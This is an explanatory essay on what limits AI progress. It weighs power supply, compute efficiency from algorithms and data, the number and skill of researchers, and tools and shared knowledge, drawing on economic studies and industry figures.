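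Batteries and flexible contracts may help sooner, because they use capacity that already exists. Engineers size a grid for a few hours of peak demand a year, and in Texas 42% of capacity went unused half the time in 2024. Some data centres can connect early if they let the utility cut their supply when the grid is strained (Fortune, 2026). With batteries or generators on site, they can keep computing during those cuts. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

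Building abroad is another option, though few countries have grids large enough for many sites of this size. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's average load but 90% of Britain's. A developer can also divide one training run among places with spare power. Each site processes part of every batch of training data, and the sites then combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites in this way, although Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

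Data centres' ability to pay more for power also creates a political problem. A study described by HEC Paris, a business school, finds that wholesale electricity prices would rise 20–40% in the worst-affected states if nobody built new power plants. Even a 40% rise would add at most 4% to the yearly cost of the data centre in the table, but households would notice the increase in their bills. Cornell researchers cited by Arshad found that data centres on four grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs their growth caused in 2025. If voters respond by blocking sites, companies won't be able to build there, however much they can pay for power.

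Together, these points make a delay of a few years more likely than a lasting limit. In December 2025, Epoch's researchers similarly argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

### Coal and the growth of industry

The broad claim rests mostly on the history of coal. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley set out the argument in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants. People burned wood for heat, and food and fodder powered the muscles of workers and animals. Land was limited, and an acre of woodland used to fuel an iron furnace couldn't grow grain, so any expansion of industry soon raised the price of food or fuel. Coal removed this limit because it stores energy from millions of years of plant growth. It supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s and over nine-tenths in the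 1850s. By Wrigley's estimate, replacing the coal of 1850 with firewood would have taken a forest one and a half times the size of England.

David Stern and Astrid Kander turned this into a growth model in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012) and fitted it to 150 years of Swedish data. In their model, output depends on energy and a combination of labour and capital, with the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use for compute and research labour. They found an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, so labour and capital can't easily make up for a lack of energy.

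If σ is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, doubling labour and capital raises output by only a third. If energy starts at 10 instead, the same doubling raises output by 83%, while doubling energy raises it by less than 5%. Extra energy therefore matters much more when energy is scarce than when it is abundant. This matches Stern and Kander's finding that growing energy use explains much of Sweden's growth before 1950, while technology that made labour more productive became the main cause afterwards.

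### Cause or company

World output and energy use have risen together for two centuries, and rich countries use more energy per person than poor ones. But richer people buy more heating, travel and goods, so growth could be causing the energy use. Economists have tried to determine which causes which by testing whether changes in one help predict later changes in the other. Bruns, Gross and Stern reviewed these studies in *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (2014) and found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole. The studies that controlled for energy prices did show a robust effect, from output to energy use.

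A strict version of the claim also fits recent American history poorly. US electricity use stayed almost flat from 2005 to 2023 while the economy grew by roughly 40%. Imports made with other countries' energy explain part of the difference, but deep learning also rose during those years, up to GPT-4. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to growth would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because most of the extra output would come from services that need little energy.

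A more basic objection is that energy did nothing for industry until people invented ways to use it. China burned coal in its ironworks nearly a thousand years ago without an industrial revolution. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 wasted so much fuel that it paid mainly at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap, and James Watt's improvements later cut its coal use by more than half. The philosopher Magnus Vinding extends this reasoning to tools of every kind. Similarly, the IEA finds that better software and hardware have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. Companies then used the savings for harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so total use kept rising.

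This objection refutes the claim that more energy by itself produces better technology, but not Wrigley's weaker position that coal was necessary, though not sufficient, for sustained industrial growth.

If energy sets the limit, AI compute will soon grow only as fast as companies can build and connect new power. Capabilities will then improve more slowly, unless chips or software become more efficient fast enough to make up for the missing electricity.

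## The case for better algorithms and better data

If chips or electricity run short, progress will depend on how much more developers can get from the hardware they have. They have made large gains before. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. By early 2026, the open-source project nanochat could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests a plausible breakdown: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better training text. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so they aren't measurements. But the hardware factor follows from a known price trend, and on a logarithmic scale cheaper hardware explains only 28% of the saving.

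Developers also differ greatly in what they get from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, though some of that gap comes from models built for special purposes.

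The same study supports the compute view for the best models, where training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. These models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the data end with GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 later did better at many tasks, probably with less training compute.

### Two ways to estimate software progress

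The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, note each new low in the training compute used to reach it, and draw a line through those lows over time. The slope of the line is the rate of software progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for a dozen levels of an index that averages ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction in training compute was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold.

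Each line runs through only a handful of models, so the slopes vary greatly. Scher found a saving of 2-fold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which works out at 5^12, or 240 million-fold, a year. Mistakes in the compute figures tend to make progress look faster, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set the record.

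The median is less sensitive to such cases. When a critic objected to including Grok 3 and the equally compute-intensive Llama 3.1-405B, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is a nearly 3-fold reduction each year. Their interval for the yearly reduction was about 2- to 6-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range. However, a later version of Ho and colleagues' paper widened the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold.

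That model assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which contradicts the findings of Mertens and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a simpler equation to the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

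C = k · ln F + b.

Capability can be modeled as C = k ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with the log of compute, and b is software quality. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting one year's improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

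Everything here depends on k, which is estimated from twelve models in three of Meta's Llama families. The first family alone implies that software improves 5-fold a year, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold. The researchers distrust the last figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons instead. Among models that shared a recipe but differed in size, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires about 3.3^(1/0.454), or 14, times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, software must provide the remaining factor of 3.5.

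Horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, as of 2026. By the same calculation, that would take about 160 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, software efficiency must be rising about 40-fold a year. This surprising figure may be right, but the exponent behind it comes from two families of 2024 models that don't reason before answering, and it may no longer hold.

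| Estimate | Method | Saving in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Lines through models of equal capability | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50, across three model families |
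| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement based on the estimates above | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know what is possible and can learn from existing models.

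Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model that predicts text to follow instructions and to reason, is the main omission from all the measured estimates. Some estimates capture part of its benefit, but companies publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to work out a trend. The omission could be large. A 2023 study in Epoch AI's table of estimates found that individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. Ho's guess of 10-fold a year includes an allowance for post-training. Benchmarks can make estimates too high, because developers train for them and scores may rise faster than usefulness.

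Forecasts are very sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, varying each uncertain input. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The share was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

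### Whether the gain is mostly better data

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would grow a millionfold in six years. It is hard to believe that better algorithms alone could achieve that. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and Epoch AI notes that their designs aren't very different. Innovations that help more at larger scale may explain part of the gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it came from better training data, which forecasters had been counting as algorithmic progress.

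Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included a great deal of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. That material is much closer to what people want models to do and to what benchmarks measure. Llama 2 probably retains more from obscure web pages, such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

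By this account, developers improve data by filtering out poor text, generating synthetic data (training material written by AI), and paying experts to write problems with worked solutions. They also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model tries to complete a purchase and a program checks the result. Millidge thinks even reinforcement learning, the largest recent change in method, depends on data, because it became practical only after better data had improved the models it starts from.

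Millidge wrote from experience and offered no detailed evidence, but proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change matters more. Patel and Han's experiment, described earlier, was very close to this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they report that six years of improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in models. Their 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users recommended. For the 2025 data, researchers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model, and used it to filter a much larger collection.

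The two gains overlap. Changing both the model and the data improved efficiency only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. That is 1.57-fold a year, well below every estimate in the table. The experiment used small models and did not cover synthetic data, paid experts or reinforcement learning, so it may have missed the most valuable data work. It may also exaggerate the benefit of filtering, because mediocre text can crowd out better text in a small model, while a large model has room to learn from both. Millidge is probably right that data contributed more than model design in ordinary language-model training at small scale. Nobody outside the AI companies has measured this for frontier models, though Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier explanation for progress in the year to February 2026, when training compute grew little.

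### Distillation and synthetic data

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, shows how much compute better data can appear to save. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face trained it to imitate BERT, a language model from Google. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and, according to Epoch AI, used 3% as much training compute. DistilBERT needed so little compute because it learned from the probabilities BERT gave to each possible word, which are much more informative than the single word an author used.

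Counted alone, DistilBERT's training was about 33 times as efficient as BERT's. But it required training BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Whether to count the larger model depends on the purpose of the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate because it aims to isolate what a final training run contributes. Scher includes them because a developer trying to catch up will use whatever models already exist.

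Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given quality about 3-fold a year. Byrnes attributes most of this drop to small models distilled from ever better large ones. The figure therefore doesn't independently support the 3-fold estimate of training efficiency, although people often quote the two together.

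Synthetic data can also improve the best models, if developers use extra compute to make it. A model given an hour on a problem may find an answer it would miss in a minute. Its developer can check the answer and add the reasoning to the training data, which helps the next model reach such answers faster. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

### The market for expert-made data

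Much of the best data comes from people who don't work at AI laboratories. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI companies. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following twelve months. For comparison, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Data therefore costs less than compute but is no longer a minor expense.

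Making training data has become more skilled work. Scale AI used to rely on large crowds of online workers and now recruits people with professional credentials. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a reported OpenAI project, Mercury, that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples for AI. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into difficult programming exercises for AI.

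Millidge compares this with the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to help write their knowledge into programs as rules. Sutton's bitter lesson was that such efforts lose to general methods with more compute. The new version combines specialists' knowledge with a general method, which learns from their examples instead of hand-written rules. Millidge still finds it discouraging, because a model that needs thousands of demonstrations to learn a job lacks something that people have, and teaching it every job this way would be slow and expensive. As a result, Millidge now expects very advanced AI to arrive somewhat later.

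### Whether data will run short

If better data has driven progress, a shortage of data could end it. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the internet doesn't grow nearly that fast. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed archive by selecting from it. A commentator who shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong expects data to run out between 2028 and 2031.

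Synthetic data and practice environments postpone the problem for tasks that a computer can simulate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can make billions of attempts at a video game and learn from the score. A model can't practise running a factory or negotiating a merger in the same way. For many jobs, nobody has recorded the relevant data, and a simulation is useful only if its designers already know what good work looks like.

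In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson accepts much of this but denies that it would stop an intelligence explosion. He first argues that software progress saves data as well as compute, so it doesn't need ever larger datasets. Researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

Data quality is a harder problem. Today's methods mostly draw on skill that people already have, so once AI surpasses the best experts, it would have to create better examples than any that exist. It would also lack training data on techniques it had just invented, whereas current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles and programs that people have written about it. Davidson expects both problems to slow progress by roughly the same proportion at every stage. Progress would then still accelerate. For example, three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would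 take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer.

This depends on the slowdown staying proportionate. It might get worse at each stage if examples become harder to check as AI moves further beyond what people understand. Davidson replies that it is easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. That is true of mathematics and much programming, but less clearly of choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to emerge. One piece of evidence in Davidson's favour is that data in many fields is already close to the level of the best experts, and AI progress sped up in 2026.

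Davidson relies on a better learning algorithm to automate the rest of the economy. People learn a job from far fewer examples than AI needs, so such an algorithm is possible, and automated researchers could look for it using digital tasks alone. It could well work elsewhere, as the Transformer did when researchers took it from text to images and sound. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each one to learn from. The argument's weakness is that it assumes AI research has already been automated, and Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay that, because few records exist of skills such as research taste.

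If better algorithms and data matter as much as chips, capabilities will keep rising quickly even when training compute grows slowly. Progress will slow when developers run out of new methods and of tasks that experts can demonstrate or computers can check.

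## The case for researchers, their number and their skill

Researchers invent better algorithms and decide which data to collect, so a shortage of new methods may come from a shortage of people who can find them. Economists have built a theory of growth on this idea and apply it to every kind of technology. In the theory's simplest version, technology advances as fast as people have new ideas, and more researchers have more ideas.

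### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from a difference between ideas and objects. Only a few people can use a particular chip at a time, but everyone can use its design, or the Transformer, at once. A company that wants to double its output needs twice as many factories and workers, but it doesn't have to invent its product again. Finding an idea takes the same work whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a small number of researchers can raise the output of a whole economy.

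In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. This is the idea production function with φ = 1. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that American research effort had risen enormously while productivity and incomes grew no faster than before, which contradicts the model. He therefore set φ below 1, the case of diminishing returns to research.

With researchers as the only input, dividing the function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

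g = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ).

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, then λ · n must equal (1 − φ) · g, so

g = n · λ/(1 − φ) = r · n.

If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology improves 2% a year. If the number stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

Michael Kremer tested the link between people and ideas over a much longer period in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Before modern industry, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population is a rough guide to technology. If more people also have more ideas, a larger population should grow by a higher percentage each year, and for most of history it did. Two thousand years ago, the world had about 170 million people, and the population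 grew by less than 0.1% a year. In the 1960s, it was over 3 billion and growing by about 2% a year.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people had better technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. These are only five cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. A large population was also not enough on its own, since China had many times Britain's population in 1750 but Britain industrialised first. Kremer makes a good case that population and invention are linked over thousands of years, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether an AI company would advance faster with twice the staff.

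### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in individual industries. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Sutton's argument for compute relies on the exponential fall in the cost of a calculation, and that fall continued because chip companies kept expanding their research. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) calls human talent, including the people who develop hardware and operate data centres, a "core engine" of the AI industry.

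The factor of 18 measures research spending adjusted for wages, not headcount. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues explain that they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers, so a dollar spent on laboratory equipment counts the same as a dollar of salary. Research effort certainly rose, but the figure can't separate the contribution of people from that of their tools. It also varies with the spending included, from 8 under the narrowest definition for the whole industry to 26 under the broadest, and is about 350 for Intel alone.

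The pattern holds well beyond chips. Spending on research to improve corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies in the sample. Cotton is an exception, at least if research on pests and weeds counts as well as research on seeds. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed a little. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, found that research productivity had declined in other countries too.

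One objection is that it is strange to expect exponential growth from a constant number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, for perhaps 25 times the effort. Measured by transistors gained per researcher, chip research has become over a million times more productive. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, saying a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For AI, percentage growth is still the sensible measure, because capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute.

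Whether research stalls as ideas get harder to find depends on how fast they get harder. Chip density grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 6.8%. Jones's formula divides the first rate by the second to get r, the return to research effort, which is about 5 for chips, a very high value. For the whole economy, effort grew 4.3% a year, and if productivity grew roughly 1.5%, r is only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the same percentage increase in effort produced about fifteen times as much growth in chip density as in economy-wide productivity.

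The same formula can test whether researchers alone could explain progress in AI. Suppose that laboratories double their research staff every year and software efficiency rises tenfold, as the Epoch AI essay guessed. Then r would have to be log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3, which is possible given the experience of the chip industry. But laboratories' experiment compute was also growing fast, and leaving it out of the calculation attributes the gains from compute to the researchers. A high r in AI could therefore mean that adding researchers greatly increases efficiency, or only that researchers had more computing power each year.

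### What AI researchers said in 2022

In June 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked American AI researchers what limited their work. It published the results in April 2023 as *"The Main Resource Is the Human"*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed paper on the same survey, *Resource Democratization*. The report's figure of more than 400 researchers covers the 410 who finished the questionnaire, while the paper's figure of more than 500 also includes the 123 who answered part of it.

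Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry. The team had compiled a list of about 31,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked as technical staff at companies. Fewer than 2% of them took part, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered.

Each respondent chose the one of their own projects from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the project's success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The 90% figure is weak evidence, since few people would say that their best work needed no special skill.

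Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would spend on first if their project's budget doubled, which is more informative because respondents had to choose. Of these, 52% would hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The 52% combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, so respondents had two ways to choose talent, but its lead over compute is still large.

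Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute. Of those surveyed, 43% said that in the previous two years they had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason, and staff shortages did not lead to significantly more revisions than compute shortages.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven progress in the whole field over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. These are the shares who strongly agreed with each answer:

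| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

These answers favour skill over numbers. Compute was the most popular explanation for past progress. Among the expected causes of future progress, better algorithms came first and "more researchers" came last. Researchers have to invent those algorithms, but respondents apparently didn't think a larger field would invent them much faster.

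The heaviest users of compute worried more than other respondents about getting enough of it, and changed their plans more often when they couldn't. CSET also reports that they were more likely to make compute their first spending priority. University researchers with very large projects were the most worried.

Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose topics to suit the compute they want to use. Researchers probably also avoid topics that need more compute than they can get. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". People who do this will rarely report that a lack of chips stopped them, even if the questions they avoid matter most to the field. An older survey that Gelles and colleagues cite found that most experts expected progress to rise by at least 50% if compute were unlimited, but nobody asked them about unlimited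 talent.

All these answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In an article for The Hill, Musser, the lead author of the CSET report, urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field and not just a few "important but anomalous language models". CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* argued that the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly. That was a fair description of most AI research in 2022, but those language models have since become the centre of the field, and AI companies' spending on compute has continued to multiply. The answers of the heavy compute users are probably the better guide for a frontier laboratory in 2026.

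### What laboratories pay

What companies pay AI researchers suggests that they consider the best ones scarce. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers with US Census records of their earnings. After adjusting for inflation, the annual earnings of the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while top university pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Many researchers moved to industry for the higher pay, and industry's share of them grew from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

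Pay has since gone much higher. In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new laboratory, offering packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Its rivals responded by poaching from Meta and from each other. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that one Meta recruit whose package was reportedly worth over $1 billion left after a year.

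High pay extends beyond a few stars. Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The total for the quarter was $1.7 billion, which implies a workforce of about 5,300. The average covers all employees, not just researchers, and includes stock as well as salary. Still, a company that spends this much per person must think good staff are very hard to replace.

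However, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, about six times its staff costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The gap may well be widening, since the compute bill grows about fourfold a year.

These totals give a rough idea of which input is the bottleneck now. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for what it produces, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of the cost. Staff make up about 15% of Anthropic's combined spending on people and compute. On that assumption, hiring 10% more people similar to its current staff would raise output by about 1.5%, and 10% more compute would raise it by about 8.5%.

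Much of that compute serves customers, and many of those employees do no research. If, for illustration, half the staff and a third of the compute were for research, labour's share would be about 20%, so the result would change little. A bigger problem is that the rule assumes Anthropic can buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. If it can't, extra compute is worth more than it costs, and the calculation understates the value of chips. The rule also applies only to small changes, so it can't predict what a hundred times more research labour would do.

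Each employee is very valuable to a laboratory, but employees as a group are probably less of a bottleneck than compute. Huge pay packages don't prove that talent matters more than chips, because they reflect the price of one employee rather than the importance of all employees together.

### Whether high pay means great skill

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the top researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most colleagues at the same laboratories. They needn't be ten times better to earn this, because, as the economist Sherwin Rosen showed, small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people can't replace one stronger one. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds but is far better known than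 the runner who came second.

AI research meets both conditions. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a small improvement is worth a lot. Epoch AI illustrates the other condition with an example of a laboratory that has enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights.

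In this example, the value of research taste depends on the supply of chips. With enough chips for twenty experiments, the outstanding researcher would find six insights and the very good one four. The difference in their value to the company would double, although neither would be more skilled. With enough chips to test every plausible idea, taste would be worth very little. Researchers' pay today may therefore be high both because each directs so much compute and because there isn't enough compute to do without good judgement.

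Hiring patterns fit this explanation. Akcigit and colleagues found that top pay is concentrated in large companies with plenty of computing power, and that researchers leaving universities go mostly to big, established employers. The recruiting company Ongig reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described "compute per researcher" as an advantage in attracting talent. Large companies also have more money, so this doesn't prove that compute raises pay, but a researcher is probably worth less to an employer with few chips.

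Some of the pay has little to do with skill. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, so a rival that hires one can benefit cheaply from another company's compute. Many also manage teams. Laboratories that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay almost anything for a slightly better chance of winning, and they may overestimate how much one person can improve that chance.

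Skill still matters. If anyone could choose good experiments, companies would hire from the many thousands of capable graduates for much less money. The high pay of top researchers suggests that they are worth much more than the average one, but it can't show whether they are twice as good or a hundred times as good.

That uncertainty matters for plans to automate research, because copying the best researcher helps much more if the gap in skill is large. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and it has also committed roughly $800 billion to compute.

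If research labour drives AI progress, that progress will slow when laboratories stop adding skilled researchers at today's rate, unless AI supplies the missing labour.

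## The case for tools and shared knowledge

Extra researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only if a shortage of thinking is holding it back. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that thinking is one bottleneck among many, because people's ability to achieve things comes mostly from their tools and from knowledge that no single person holds.

In 2022 Vinding traced much of the disagreement about AI to two meanings of "intelligence". The word can mean individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive ability helps people achieve goals, but reaching the moon also took rockets, fuel, factories and the separate skills of a great many people. Vinding describes two extreme models, which differ in how much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual minds.

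| | Mind model (Vinding's Model 1) | Tool model (Vinding's Model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the ability to achieve goals that comes from individual cognition | Very large | Fairly modest |
| Role of human thinking in limiting growth | By far the main bottleneck | One important bottleneck among many |
| Time machines will take to overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth | Perhaps weeks or months | Many decades, or even centuries |
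| Result | An economy that doubles within months or weeks | Growth close to existing trends |

Someone could accept that thinking is only one of many bottlenecks and still expect explosive growth, if machines eventually ease enough of the others.

Vinding finds the tool model much more plausible, for three main reasons. Human brains have barely changed in 20,000 years, and some groups then had brains 15–20% larger than today's average, so better tools and culture must explain most of the growth since. Machines have also been far better than humans at some mental tasks, such as arithmetic, since about 1950, and no explosion followed. Finally, the world economy's growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even as computers did more of the work. The economy doubled roughly three times after 1960, and Vinding finds no earlier case in which growth was slower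 after three doublings than before them.

Machines already help to build better machines. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs each generation of chips on computers that contain its latest chips, so every improvement helps with the next one. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Bloom and colleagues' figures fit this account, since Intel's research effort rose about 350-fold while chips improved at a steady rate. Vinding expects similar trouble even with a million times as many agents working on better software, because shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad reaches the related conclusion that predictions of runaway self-improvement depend on implausible assumptions about growth.

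### The collective brain

Vinding draws on research into how culture evolves. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that an invention doesn't depend on a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. People copy what seems to work, often without knowing why, and sometimes combine two ideas, make a small improvement or get lucky. Over many generations, a society accumulates techniques that none of its members could reinvent in a lifetime. Intelligent explorers have repeatedly failed to survive in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local know-how.

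According to this theory, innovation speeds up when more people are in contact with each other, when they pass on knowledge more accurately, and when their ideas are more varied. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by rising seas fits the theory, but it can't separate the benefit of having more thinkers from the benefit of connecting them.

The theory may also give inventors too little credit. *Not by transmission alone*, an article from the same field, says that most research on cultural evolution has looked at how ideas spread and which ones survive, and that too little has looked at how people come up with them.

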